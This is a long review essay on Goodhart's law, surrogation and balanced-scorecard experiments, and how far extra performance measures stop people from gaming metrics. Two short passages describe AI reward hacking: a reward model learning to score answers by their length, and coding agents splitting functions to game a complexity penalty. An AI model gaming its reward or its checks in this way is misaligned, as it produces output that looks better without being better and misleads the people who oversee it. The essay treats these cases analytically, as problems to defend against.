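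Index builders face the same difficulty. The OECD handbook warns that two highly correlated indicators may count the same thing twice. In its example of an e-business index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The handbook advises considering what the indicators measure as well as their correlation, since correlated indicators may still measure different things.

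One weighting method in the handbook assumes that errors are independent across indicators. If the firm used it on its five measures, it would calculate an error variance of 0.17 for its estimates of ability. If the errors really had a correlation of 0.6, the true error variance would be 0.50, the same as for a sensible estimate from just one measure.

### Which Goodhart effects averaging reduces

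The formula for shared error treats the errors as fixed, but people and AI systems can create new ones once a measure becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. They analyse a single measure and say only that similar dynamics apply to several measures.

Chance error causes regressional Goodhart. The highest score usually owes something to luck, so the winner is usually less good than the score suggests. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but averaging reduces it to the extent that the errors are independent. It is the easiest type of Goodhart to correct, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, because someone who knows the size of the error can mark the score down. The shares in the last table are the factors to use for this correction.

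Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values so extreme that the usual relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than their design allows. Five instruments of the same model would all read too low, so their average would too. An instrument that works on a different principle might help.

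This is more dangerous when the errors have a long tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the shape of the tail determines whether pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal or harms it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that it also matters how the errors depend on the goal, and suggests combining several measures to reduce variance. That should help with moderate errors. But if the errors follow a power law, the average still has a long tail, because one enormous error can dominate it. A median of five measures would be safer, since it stays within the range of the other three even if two are badly wrong.

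In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated for a reason that stops holding when someone tries to raise the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two school tests with correlated scores. If a teacher trains general test-taking skill, both scores and their average can rise without a matching gain in knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example with a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. If informative answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better. Averaging several reward models doesn't help if they have all learned to score length.

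Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly untrue) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Before the bounty, the number of dead cobras might have been a fair guide to how many cobras people had hunted down. Nobody could have found the flaw in past records, because nobody yet had a reason to breed cobras. Similarly, a firm that estimates *r* from data collected before the measures affected pay may find nearly independent errors, and then see one new trick raise every score.

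### Gaming all the measures at once

People often recommend using several measures on the grounds that nobody could game them all. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) argues that if research groups differed more and faced more varied metrics, scientists could not feasibly game all the metrics, and at some point would do better to simply try to contribute to science.

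*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) gives similar advice for AI agents trying to lower a penalty score. An agent penalised for complex code might split it into far too many small functions, which improves the score but makes the code harder to read. The paper suggests using several "orthogonal" measures, looking for known gaming strategies, and auditing the scores against human judgement.

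This argument depends on the measures having independent errors. Suppose any given trick has a 20% chance of working on each of five measures. If the measures fail independently, the chance that it works on all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all have the same flaw, the chance is still 20%. Measures that look different can share a flaw. For example, splitting up code would satisfy both a limit on function length and a limit on complexity.

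Even if their errors are independent, five measures offer limited protection against a system that searches for tricks. If it tries 10,000 tricks, it should find about three that fool all five measures.

If a scorecard takes the arithmetic mean of five measures, gaming one is enough to raise the result, because 50 false points on that measure add 10 to the mean. If it takes the minimum, someone with equal scores on all five would have to raise every one to improve the result. The claim that people must game every measure therefore fits minimums and pass marks much better than averages, but it fails even for those if one action raises all the scores.

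### Secrecy, randomisation and judging after the fact

Manheim discusses several other tools for designers, each with a drawback. He argues from examples rather than trials, so his account is more useful for spotting trade-offs than for estimating their size.

Adding different measures (diversification) can protect neglected parts of the goal, as the count of help pages did at the support desk. Manheim adds that even a rough measure can help. But diversification leaves people less sure what to focus on, as Ridgway objected, and the designer has to work out how people could game each new measure. Testing pupils in more subjects does not prevent cheating, and it takes more class time.

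When a measure is secret, people know the goal but not the measure, just as pupils know the subject of an exam but not the questions. If they didn't know the subject either, they would have little reason to study. Secrets also leak, and people infer them from who gets rewarded, so secrecy works best for a measure that the designer uses once and then replaces. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that publishing an AI system's metrics can make them easier to game, but argues that outsiders who can't see the metrics will understand the system poorly, including any bias in it.

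Randomisation leaves people unsure which measures will count, or by how much. Manheim says this makes gaming harder and less rewarding, but can also seem unfair and weakens the link between reward and goal. The benefit depends on what scheme it replaces. To a worker who cares only about her average pay, choosing one of five measures at random is the same as giving each a weight of one fifth. Choosing one would save the firm the cost of collecting the other four, but a worker who dislikes risk would want compensation for it.

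A designer can also choose the measures or their weights after seeing the results. She can then drop a measure that people have plainly gamed, and people who expect this have less reason to game it. But she can also drop measures to favour her friends or to justify a decision she has already made. Feedback also comes late, which makes it less effective. Manheim suggests announcing the procedure beforehand, limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting measures from a fixed list, and having an uninvolved third party decide. Like Budde's discretionary bonus, this works only if the people being judged trust whoever decides.

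## Laboratory experiments on surrogation

Pay formulas, pass marks and secret measures influence people who know that the measure isn't the goal, but they do much less for a manager who has stopped noticing the difference. To learn whether extra measures help such a manager, researchers need to find out whether she still distinguishes the measure from the goal. The most direct way is an experiment in which participants play the manager of an imaginary firm.

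### How an experiment can detect surrogation

Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so they infer them from choices. Suppose a participant plays the manager of a repair shop whose strategy is to satisfy its customers, and she sees the score from a customer survey. She can fund one of two projects, which cost the same. Sending survey reminders to happy customers would raise the score by 8 points and change nothing else. Faster repairs would raise it by 3 points and deal with the most common complaint. The researcher wrote the case, so he knows that faster repairs serve the strategy better. A participant who picks the reminders has put the measure (the survey score) ahead of the construct (customer satisfaction).

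If her bonus rises with the score, though, she could know that faster repairs are better and still pick the reminders for the money. To rule this out, the researcher can ask about a decision that doesn't affect her pay, such as which project the firm should fund after she leaves. If she still picks the reminders, money can't be the reason, and she has probably come to treat the score as satisfaction. Without such a check, researchers have trouble telling surrogation from an ordinary response to pay.

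### Paying on one measure or several

The most direct evidence on the usual remedy comes from 2012 experiments by Choi and colleagues, which found less surrogation when pay depended on several measures of a construct. The paper's abstract describes surrogation as "less prevalent" with several measures, but it gives no figure for the size of the effect and doesn't suggest that surrogation disappeared. A fall from 60% of managers to 50% would fit that description, as would a fall from 60% to 5%, so the abstract doesn't show how much a company would gain by collecting more measures.

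The comparison also involved pay, so a company that shows its managers four measures of satisfaction but pays them on one has not adopted the remedy that Choi and colleagues tested. Its managers can see that the measures give different results, but they have a reason to care about only one.

Changing the number of measures in a pay scheme also changes either how much money depends on each one or the total bonus. Suppose a manager's £1,000 bonus depends entirely on a satisfaction survey, and her firm then spreads it equally over four measures of satisfaction. She now has four measures to remind her that none fully captures satisfaction. But only £250 now depends on the survey, and Harris and Tayler argue that a measure is conspicuous partly because pay depends on it. If the firm instead pays up to £1,000 on each measure, the amount that depends on the survey stays the same, but the maximum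 total bonus rises to £4,000.

A third group would help separate the two explanations. The firm could pay this group £250 based on the survey and £750 as fixed salary. If they surrogated as little as the group with four measures, the smaller bonus would explain the improvement and the extra measures would have added nothing. This matters because cutting a bonus is much cheaper than collecting new data.

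### Several measures of what?

Choi and colleagues tested several measures of one construct, so their experiments don't show that a scorecard with one measure for each construct works.

UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* describes a mining company that gets a high sustainability rating from a rating agency and believes its sustainability strategy has succeeded, although it has done no lasting good for the local communities. If the company put the rating on a scorecard with profit, accidents and staff turnover, its managers would have four measures, but only the rating would measure sustainability, so none of the others could contradict it. To match the treatment in the experiments, the company would need more measures of sustainability, such as river pollution or the incomes of nearby households.

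A scorecard with one measure per construct can still change where people put their attention. Joanna Van Meerbeeck and colleagues found a similar effect with lists of risks in an experiment included in the American Accounting Association's management accounting abstracts (2026). Half the participants received a list with environmental, social and governance risks in a separate category, and the other half received a list that spread these risks among the traditional categories. The separate category led participants to allocate more to managing these risks, but only when the company's mission statement expressed a genuine commitment to doing so. It made no difference when the statement presented this work as a way to secure financial results.

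The participants in that experiment changed where they put resources, which is weak evidence of whether they confused a measure with a construct. The experiment also used categories of risk instead of performance measures. The result is still consistent with the idea that a separate line on a scorecard mainly protects a goal from neglect. Van Meerbeeck and colleagues warn that a separate category can lead managers to favour it at the expense of other risks.

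### Does a longer scorecard give people more to surrogate on?

Earlier experiments found that surrogation gets worse when pay depends on a measure. The seminar paper *Surrogation* finds that the presence of a measure is enough to cause it, even when no pay is involved. If so, removing a measure from the bonus formula may reduce surrogation but won't reliably end it.

Surrogation is a bigger problem when a scorecard covers several constructs with one measure each than when it covers only one. Suppose, for illustration, that each measure has a 30% chance of replacing its construct in a manager's mind. With four constructs, the chance that she surrogates on at least one is 76%, if the four cases are independent. The average number of constructs she surrogates on rises from 0.3 to 1.2.

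The other three measures may still be worth keeping. Without them, she might not think about the constructs they represent at all, and a manager who mistakes the accident count for safety is at least thinking about accidents. The longer scorecard may therefore reduce neglect while increasing surrogation. A company that only surveys its managers about whether they confuse measures with goals would detect the increase in surrogation but not the reduction in neglect.

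Using several measures of a construct such as satisfaction could either increase or reduce surrogation. A manager has more numbers that she could mistake for satisfaction itself, but she also has more chances to notice that they differ. The experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that the second effect is stronger when pay depends on all the measures. This is less certain when pay depends on none of them, because managers then have less reason to look at more than one.

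### Choosing the strategy

Researchers have also tested remedies other than adding measures. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers surrogated less when they took part in choosing the strategy. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not produce the same reduction, even though deliberation is a large part of choosing.

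The lack of a reduction in surrogation from deliberation is hard to reconcile with Harris and Tayler's explanation that involvement helps employees understand the objective. Deliberating about a strategy should also help people understand it, so it should have reduced surrogation if understanding were enough. Perhaps people who choose a strategy feel that it belongs to them and keep it in mind afterwards. The abstract mentions buy-in but does not report a test of that explanation.

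Choi and colleagues conclude that involvement in choosing the strategy appears to be both necessary and sufficient to mitigate surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong if it covers every remedy, because their own earlier experiments reduced surrogation by changing the number of measures in the pay scheme. The claim makes more sense if it only compares kinds of involvement. A company that holds a workshop to discuss a strategy its board has already chosen should not expect the workshop to reduce surrogation much.

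Akinyele describes the 2013 study as showing that managers must take part in choosing the strategy measures, but the experiment was about choosing the strategy itself. Letting each department pick its own indicators for a strategy the firm has already fixed might help, but that would need separate evidence.

### Letting managers change the measures

*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (Wang, Cheng and Chang, 2023) comes closer to testing that. Its 2 × 2 experiment on product innovation independently varied whether the performance measurement system was flexible and how fast the business environment was changing.

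In a flexible system, managers can adapt their measures as they carry out the strategy. UNSW BusinessThink, which interviewed the three researchers, gives the example of a car company that wants to be innovative and counts the new features in each model. Its managers could put all their effort into adding gadgets. If customers started to care more about after-sales service, managers with a flexible system could add a measure of new services, while those with a fixed system would have to keep counting features.

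Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was more dynamic and when the investment decisions had opportunity costs, so that choosing one investment meant giving up another. Both conditions make sense, because in a stable market the right to change a measure may never come up, so it doesn't prompt anyone to think. A manager who can fund every project doesn't have to choose between the one that raises the measure and the one that serves the strategy, so surrogation may not affect her decisions.

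The researchers propose that inviting managers to consider whether the measures are suitable makes them more aware that measures and strategy differ. If so, managers might benefit even without changing any measures. But the car example ends with an additional measure, so flexibility and extra measures may work together. An experiment could separate their effects by giving one group a measure of services from the start and another group the right to add it.

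Outside the laboratory, a manager who can rewrite her measures can also drop the ones that make her look bad. UNSW BusinessThink recommends a bottom-up approach in which line managers help design the system and may adjust measures to their own situation. This could reduce surrogation among honest managers but make it easier for dishonest ones to game the measures. The company would probably want someone else to approve the changes, but if approval is slow or rare, managers may stop thinking about whether the measures fit.

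### Does it help to think harder?

*Surrogation* also supports the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than not surrogating, as attribute substitution would suggest. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of neural activity.

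The researchers compared the brain's response to phrases about measures with its response to phrases about strategy. The measure phrases produced more activity than the strategy phrases in regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones, and less activity in regions that respond more to abstract words. So the brain seems to process something like "survey score" as more concrete than something like "delight the customer". This unsurprising result supports one of the conditions on Harris and Tayler's list, that the measure is concrete while the objective is abstract.

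Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. Black and colleagues take this as support for the view that more cognitive involvement can reduce surrogation. But people who are naturally careful may both take longer and surrogate less, so making a hasty manager wait wouldn't necessarily make her surrogate less. To test whether slowing people down reduces surrogation, researchers would have to assign them at random to decide quickly or slowly.

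If avoiding surrogation does take effort, the length of a scorecard matters. Remembering the flaws in twenty measures during a monthly review is much harder than remembering the flaws in two measures of satisfaction, and a tired manager might just count how many are on target. An experiment with a handful of measures can't show at what point adding more starts to do more harm than good.

The finding about effort also seems to conflict with the 2013 experiment, in which deliberating about strategy did not help. Participants who deliberated were thinking about which strategy was best. To avoid surrogation later, they may need to think about how well the measure represents that strategy at the time they make a decision. The flexible system in the experiment by Wang and colleagues encourages this kind of thinking, which could explain the different results, but this is a guess.

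### A null result, and a bonus that explains too much

Akinyele tested whether a firm's culture affects surrogation. He recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were not necessarily managers, though 84% had more than five years of work experience.

Each participant played the general manager of a water treatment plant in "Sparky City" and had to reduce costs. A consultant offered nine chemical treatments for the water, and the case listed how much each would save and how much it would lower water quality. All nine met the quality standard, but participants also read that lower-quality water could seriously affect people who were very old, very young or in poor health. Akinyele measured surrogation by the number of the option each participant chose, from 1 to 9, with higher numbers indicating more surrogation.

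Half the participants received a fixed sum worth $5 for their decision. The others received a bonus of 20% of the plant's savings, converted from an invented currency. Akinyele also varied the description of the city council. In the control-dominant culture, the council was rigid and wanted to maximise savings regardless of the consultant's warnings, as long as the water met the standard. In the flexibility-dominant culture, it wanted savings but also took warnings into account.

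| Culture | Average score with fixed pay | Average score with savings bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Control-dominant | 4.85 | 7.20 |
| Flexibility-dominant | 4.26 | 6.76 |

The bonus raised the score by about 2.4 points, or roughly one standard deviation, which is a large effect. Culture made a difference of about half a point, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.345). The bonus had about the same effect under both council cultures.

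Participants noticed the difference between the councils, rating the rigid one 6.35 on average for being controlling and the flexible one 2.58, so the null result was not because they skipped the description. But with 80 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of culture of about −0.6 to 1.6 points. The upper end is two-thirds of the effect of the bonus, so the result doesn't show that culture is irrelevant.

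Akinyele's experiment also used a weak version of culture, since participants spent a few minutes reading a paragraph about a city council, while employees experience a company's rituals for years. FM magazine reports that in real companies the values, rituals, cues and stories around performance metrics can strongly influence what managers choose. That conclusion comes from two case studies, which can't isolate the effect of culture as an experiment can.

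The effect of the bonus is hard to interpret because participants on the bonus earned more by choosing an option with larger savings, while participants on fixed pay did not. Someone who understood the risk to sick residents might still have picked a high-saving option for the money. Akinyele allows for this by counting it as surrogation when managers consciously ignore everything except the measures they are paid on. Under the narrower definition, in which people treat the measure as the construct, such a deliberate choice is not surrogation.

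Another mismatch is that savings were not meant to measure water safety in the way that a survey score is meant to measure customer satisfaction. Cost and safety are separate aims, so when a bonus leads people to favour cost, that looks more like effort diversion, the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, than surrogation. The culture condition makes the results harder to interpret, because a participant who chose large savings under the rigid council was doing what her employer wanted.

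Akinyele explains his predictions with inattentional blindness, in which people who concentrate on one thing fail to notice another. A driver watching a red light, for example, may not see a pedestrian. If people overlook whatever they aren't watching, putting a measure of water safety next to the savings figure should help, even if it is the only measure of safety. But under attribute substitution, in which people mistake measures for constructs, they may mistake the new measure for safety itself. Akinyele's experiment can't show which theory is right, because all the participants saw figures for both savings and water quality.

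### When a target replaces a person's own judgement

A quantitative target can also do harm when it replaces the judgment of a committed manager who would have made a better decision without it. In an experiment by Victoria Fung, which also appears in the abstracts of the American Accounting Association, participants decided how much to invest in environmental improvements, some with a quantitative target and some without. Those without a target had to judge for themselves how much was reasonable, and Fung expected them to draw partly on their own norms about corporate responsibility.

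Compared with having no target, a target of low to moderate difficulty reduced investment by managers with strong norms but did not change investment by managers with weak norms.

One explanation is attribute substitution, in which the managers replaced a hard question, "How much should we do for the environment?", with an easier one, "Have we met the target?" But they may have reasonably inferred, without confusing the two, that their employer had thought about the amount and wanted no more than that. Either way, the result suggests that counterbalancing measures with modest targets can be counterproductive. A firm that adds an easy quality target to a speed bonus could get less quality from the people who already cared about it.

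Adding a measure that could contradict the first one helps only if people want to know what it shows, and some committed people apparently don't. In two experiments in the same collection, Laura Wang, Michael Williamson and Huaxiang Yin found that people highly motivated to advance a social mission were less likely to seek information about the impact of their work when the work benefited a charity than when it benefited themselves. This was true both when the information would only confirm that past efforts had worked and when it would guide future action.

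### From short tasks to real jobs

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can write a case in which one option clearly serves the strategy better, then count how many people choose it. In a company, nobody can be sure which project would satisfy customers most, and people who avoid surrogation still have to make that judgement. So an experiment can show that a remedy makes people look past the measure, but this doesn't mean they would then make good decisions in a company.

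Participants who receive several measures, or permission to change them, might also guess that the researcher considers the measures imperfect. The remedies are meant to work partly through this hint, but a hint that influences people during a short task could lose its effect in a job. A manager who sees the same four measures of satisfaction every month for three years may end up averaging them in her head and treating the average as satisfaction.

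Short tasks could also understate surrogation. Harris and Tayler's survey manager lost sight of satisfaction only after many charts and review meetings. A volunteer seeing a measure for the first time has not had time to form that habit, so it is hard to say whether experiments make extra measures look better or worse than they would be in practice.

People also need time and opportunity to game a measure. Akinyele's participants chose from a list of nine options. They could not falsify the water tests or find another option that improved only the figures. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who recognize a measure's limits would use that understanding to serve customers or to manipulate the score.

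Online experiments and student laboratories have a more practical weakness, because participants talk to each other. Razvan Ghita, Andreas Ostermaier and Florian Elsinger, also in the American Accounting Association's abstracts, estimate that 6–11% of participants in two university laboratories and on two online platforms had received information from others. A participant who hears beforehand that she should ignore the survey score will appear less prone to surrogation than she is. If this happens equally in every group, it will tend to make a remedy's effect look smaller.

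Much of this evidence also comes from overlapping teams, which is normal in a young field. William Tayler is an author of both papers with Choi and Hecht, the brain-imaging study, and the article with Harris that popularised the idea among managers. Wang and colleagues, a separate group in Australia, tested flexibility, so their experiment doesn't replicate the finding about several measures. A useful replication would keep the total bonus constant, include a group with a smaller bonus on one measure, and compare several measures of one construct with one measure for each of several constructs.

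## Whether evaluators use the whole scorecard

An extra measure can restrain a manager only if the person who judges her results gives it weight. Suppose the director of the support desk announces ideal weights for tickets solved, help pages and false solutions, but looks only at the ticket count when she awards bonuses. A worker who expects this will write no help pages and mark unsolved tickets as solved, just as he would if the ticket count were the only measure.

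### Common and unique measures

Under the balanced scorecard, each division is supposed to choose measures that fit its own strategy, so head office sees common measures, which every division reports, and unique measures, which only one does. Lipe and Salterio (2000), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, tested whether evaluators use both kinds.

Fifty-eight MBA students read a case about a clothing company with two divisions, RadWear, which sold clothes to urban teenagers, and WorkWear, which sold business uniforms. Each division's scorecard had 16 measures, four each for financial, customer, internal process, and learning and growth. In every category, two measures were common to both divisions and two were unique to each. Both divisions reported repeat sales, for example, but only RadWear had a mystery-shopper rating and only WorkWear counted errors in catalogue orders. The students read each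 division's strategy, saw the target and result for every measure, and rated both managers on a 100-point scale.

The researchers varied the results on the common and unique measures separately. According to *Using the Balanced Scorecard* (Gagne, Hollister and Tully, 2006), all results beat their targets, by an average of about 6.5% in the weaker condition and 10.6% in the stronger one. Managers got higher ratings when their results on the common measures were strong. Strong results on the unique measures, which made up half of the scorecard, had no detectable effect on ratings.

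Taylor (2004) summarises the experiment and concludes that people still judge performance on "common, financial measures". The experiment does not support the word "financial", because the common measures were spread evenly over all four categories. In real companies, however, common measures do tend to be financial. Weiler (2020), in *Mitigating Common Measures Bias*, explains that financial measures are easier to define in the same way for every division, so evaluators who prefer common measures will often prefer financial ones.

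Researchers observed this preference for shared measures before the scorecard existed. In a 1974 experiment that Weiler describes, Slovic and MacPhillamy asked people to estimate two students' grades. Participants saw English scores for both students, a quantitative aptitude score for only one, and a need-to-achieve score for only the other. They gave more weight to English, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy or told them not to favor the shared score. The usual explanation is that unshared measures take more mental effort to compare. An evaluator can compare two divisions' repeat sales directly, but to compare a mystery-shopper rating with an error rate, she has to work out what each one means for its division.

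Counterbalancing measures often have to be specific to one kind of work. A bug rate reveals careless programming, and a returns rate reveals pushy selling. If head office compares the programming and sales departments on cost and output because both report them, it will overlook the measures meant to expose gaming.

### Results under one heading

The scorecard's four categories also affect ratings. In the first experiment of a 2002 follow-up, with 78 MBA students, Lipe and Salterio found that evaluators gave less weight to several good or bad results when they all fell in one category. An evaluator may form one impression of each category and then combine the four, so that four bad customer results count as little more than a single bad rating for the customer category.

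Whether that is a mistake depends on how much error the measures share. An evaluator is right to discount four customer measures that all come from the same survey, but if they come from separate sources, discounting them loses evidence. The headings don't show whether the measures share a source.

### Large misses get noticed

Gagne and colleagues repeated the 2000 experiment with bigger differences. Results were now 20% above target or 20% below it. They had usable answers from 38 MBA and senior accounting students, whose average ratings were as follows:

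| | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target |
|---|---|---|
| Common measures above target | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Common measures below target | 75.0 | 68.8 |

Good unique measures raised the average rating by 13.5 points (*p* = 0.004), compared with 8.7 points for good common measures (*p* = 0.056). Gagne and colleagues conclude that evaluators use unique measures and that there is no evidence in their data that evaluators underweight them. The second claim is less certain, because a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −8 to 17 points for the difference between the two effects (unique minus common). Common measures could still have mattered somewhat more.

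They suggest two reasons for the different result. Small differences on an unfamiliar measure may not seem worth the effort of interpreting, and people may react mainly to whether a manager hit her targets. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't separate their effects. The participants' preparation may also have contributed, since they had read about balanced scorecards, discussed them and built one beforehand. Another possible reason is that each participant saw two divisions with identical results relative to target, so comparing the divisions on their common measures would have revealed nothing.

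If size is the explanation, a counterbalancing measure will mostly alert evaluators to large problems, such as a collapse in quality. They would overlook a decline of a few per cent a year, which is probably how a lot of corner-cutting looks at first. Weiler's later experiments are consistent with this explanation, since the bias came back when one division's results were 8% above target and the other's were 2% above.

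The table also suggests that evaluators may score managers more by the worse of the two sets of measures than by their average. Missing the targets on one set lowered a manager's score by 16 to 21 points, while missing the other set as well lowered it by at most another 6. With so few participants, though, the pattern could be chance (*p* = 0.10).

### Attempts to correct the bias

Dilla and Steinbart (2005) studied participants who had been trained in the balanced scorecard through lectures, readings and developing scorecards for two organisations. According to *Preventing Bias in the Balanced Scorecard Implementation for Performance Assessment*, these participants used both common and unique measures to rate managers and allocate bonuses, but still relied more on the common ones. Weiler points out that the study had no untrained control group.

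In Weiler's first experiment, 111 undergraduates rated two managers, watched a short video and then rated them again on the same information. Half saw a three-minute introduction to the balanced scorecard, and the others saw a video on how to use a semicolon. Those who saw the scorecard video later said they gave more weight to non-financial measures. But of the weights they stated, only the weight on one division's financial measures predicted how their ratings changed. A second experiment replaced the video with a hands-on exercise and produced much the same result.

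So evaluators can sincerely report using the whole scorecard when they don't. Rich (2007), in *Interpreting the balanced scorecard*, similarly found that managers' decisions did not always reflect the factors they had initially considered important. To learn which measures affect ratings, a company should compare its past ratings with the scorecards behind them, because evaluators who are asked may only repeat what they learned in training.

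Roberts, Albright and Hibbets (2004) changed the procedure instead. Participants scored each of the 16 measures separately, and a formula combined the scores into an overall result, which participants could adjust if they disagreed. According to Weiler, this reduced the bias. That makes sense, because evaluators no longer have to hold 16 results in their heads, and measures they would have skipped now count toward the total. But someone has to choose how much weight the formula gives each measure.

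Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, tried two approaches that leave the weights to evaluators. One required evaluators to justify their ratings to a superior, and the other gave them an independent report confirming the quality of the measures. Each approach alone increased the use of unique measures. The report did not make the 16 numbers easier to process, so evaluators may neglect unfamiliar measures partly because they don't trust them. An outside check would help evaluators trust the measures even if it found no false figures.

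Telling evaluators what the measures are for also helps, but only if the explanation is thorough. Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, found that when people had information about how measures were linked to a division's strategy, they relied more on the linked measures than on common measures. Without that information, they relied more on the common measures. Humphrey and Trotman (2011), whose work Weiler reviews, found that the bias toward common measures went away only when evaluators had detailed strategy information and every measure was linked to the strategy. Lipe and Salterio's students had also read the divisions' strategies and still showed the bias, so a short statement of strategy is evidently not enough.

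The evidence on feedback is more mixed. In an experiment reported in *The balanced scorecard* (Kang and Fredin, 2012), evaluators favoured common measures unless they received feedback on the importance of using all the measures. This seems to conflict with the 1974 study, in which a direct instruction failed. Krumwiede and colleagues (2013) gave evaluators feedback after every round on which measures predicted future performance, and this reduced the bias. People with long experience of evaluating staff also showed less of it. The results may differ partly because feedback that explains why a measure matters works better than an instruction to pay attention to it.

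### When measures overlap

Most of these experiments test whether evaluators look at every measure. Evaluators may also have trouble making sense of several measures of the same thing, the version of the remedy that Choi and colleagues found to reduce surrogation.

Farrell (2002), in *Effects of Multiple Performance Measures, Multicollinearity, and Task Structure on Individuals' Judgment Performance*, gave participants past figures for product quality and customer satisfaction. Participants estimated how the two were related, then predicted satisfaction from new quality figures. When the measures of quality were highly correlated, adding more of them made participants' estimates of the relationship less accurate, and participants applied those estimates less consistently. Adding measures did not have these effects when the correlation was low.

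Participants seemed to know that the overlap mattered but not how to adjust for it. Drawing their attention to the objective behind the measures, as well as the measures themselves, didn't help either.

Good measures of the same construct are usually correlated because they all respond to it. Using several may therefore reduce surrogation but make a manager worse at predicting what a change in them means. Farrell tested prediction, not surrogation, so nobody has shown both effects in the same people. The results, like the formula for shared error, at least suggest choosing measures that fail in different ways.

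### A bank that left the weights to superiors

Students rating imaginary managers have nothing at stake. In *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures*, Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) followed for several years a real bonus plan at an international retail bank they call Global Financial Services. The bank had a balanced scorecard but let superiors decide how much each measure counted.

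According to Martin's summary of the study, superiors gave more weight to financial measures than to non-financial ones. They also ignored some measures on the scorecard, brought in factors that weren't on it and changed their criteria from one period to the next.

Some of this could have been good judgement. A superior who knows that roadworks closed the street outside a branch should take that into account, even though it isn't on the scorecard. It can also be sensible to rely less on a noisy measure, as the incentive models recommend. But if superiors had weighted the measures by how informative they were, the non-financial measures that best predicted later financial results should have counted for more than the others, and they did not.

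Other features of the measures had more influence. Measures with targets got more weight than those without. Among the financial and customer measures, those built from several indicators got more weight than those based on a single item, and objective measures got more than subjective ones. The pattern didn't hold for measures of strategy. Evaluators may therefore ignore a counterbalancing measure if the company doesn't set a target for it.

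Branch managers complained of favouritism in the awards, and the bank eventually replaced the scorecard with a bonus formula based only on revenue. This ended the arguments about weights but also removed the balance between measures. The study covered one bank and had no similar bank with fixed weights for comparison, so it can't show whether a fixed formula using the same measures would have lasted.

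Other companies also seem to favor financial measures, even without a dispute. Weiler cites a 2005 analysis of *Fortune*'s most admired companies, all of which used financial criteria to set their chief executives' pay, while 42% used customer criteria and 10% used criteria for employee growth.

### Fixed or discretionary weights

Fixed weights would have prevented most of what went wrong at the bank. Superiors could not have skipped a measure or changed the rules between periods, and branch managers would have known what determined their bonuses. But they would also have known exactly how much a point on each measure was worth, and so which one to inflate for the easiest gain. The formula would have paid bonuses for false points even if the superior knew they were false.

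Discretion lets a superior refuse to pay for a faked survey result, but she can just as easily disregard an honest one. Kuang (2018) argues that subjective evaluation can use relevant information that a firm can't write into a contract, but that favouritism or limited attention may undermine it. The evidence suggests that the superior's attention will drift back to a few familiar numbers. Her staff will notice, and the rest of the scorecard will then give them no reason to change what they do.

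The procedure that Roberts and colleagues tested falls between the two, because a formula produces an initial rating that the evaluator may change. It corrected the evaluators' neglect, but the managers they rated were hypothetical and could not learn to game the formula. A company that tried it could require a written reason for each adjustment and review the adjustments once a year. If most adjustments moved ratings closer to what the financial results alone would have given, the company's superiors would be favoring financial results, as the bank's did.

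## Experiments that reward or monitor more than one dimension of work

The evaluators in those experiments rated work that imaginary managers had already done. To test whether a second measure changes the work itself, researchers have to give people real tasks and vary what they pay for or how closely they monitor the work. The simplest case has two dimensions, quantity and quality. A firm that pays for quantity worries that quality will suffer, so it adds a measure of quality as a counterweight.

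### A bonus for speed in Chinese factories

The value of a counterbalancing measure depends on how much damage the quantity bonus does without it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, measured this damage in five factories in Fujian province, China. The 126 workers packed and finished wall clocks, alarms and GPS attachments, or made parts for clocks. Managers knew how many units each worker produced, but they checked at most 5% of units for quality and did not record who had made them, so workers risked little by being careless.

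After a baseline round, the researchers offered a bonus to a randomly chosen half of the workers in each session, usually for a day. In one session, a worker earned an extra 0.2 yuan for every unit above 700 an hour. The other half only got a letter thanking them for their hard work. The two halves then swapped. The bonus was generous, at about 40% of base pay. Inspectors hired by the researchers checked every unit without the workers' knowledge and noted who had made it, so quality was a held-out measure.

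Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised hourly output by about 16%. Hong and colleagues estimate that it also raised defects by 72%, but this figure is hard to interpret. They used logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm and about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, they had to add a tiny number to every record. In the simple averages, defects rose by about a third, from 1.2% to 1.6% of the mistakes workers could have made (*p* = 0.06).

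Nearly all of this came from the 64 workers whose factories paid them a flat hourly wage. The other 62 already earned a piece rate, a fixed amount per unit.

| Base pay | Round | Change in hourly output from baseline | Average defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Baseline | | 1.904% |
| Flat wage | Letter only | +21% | 2.367% |
| Flat wage | Bonus | +50% | 3.161% |
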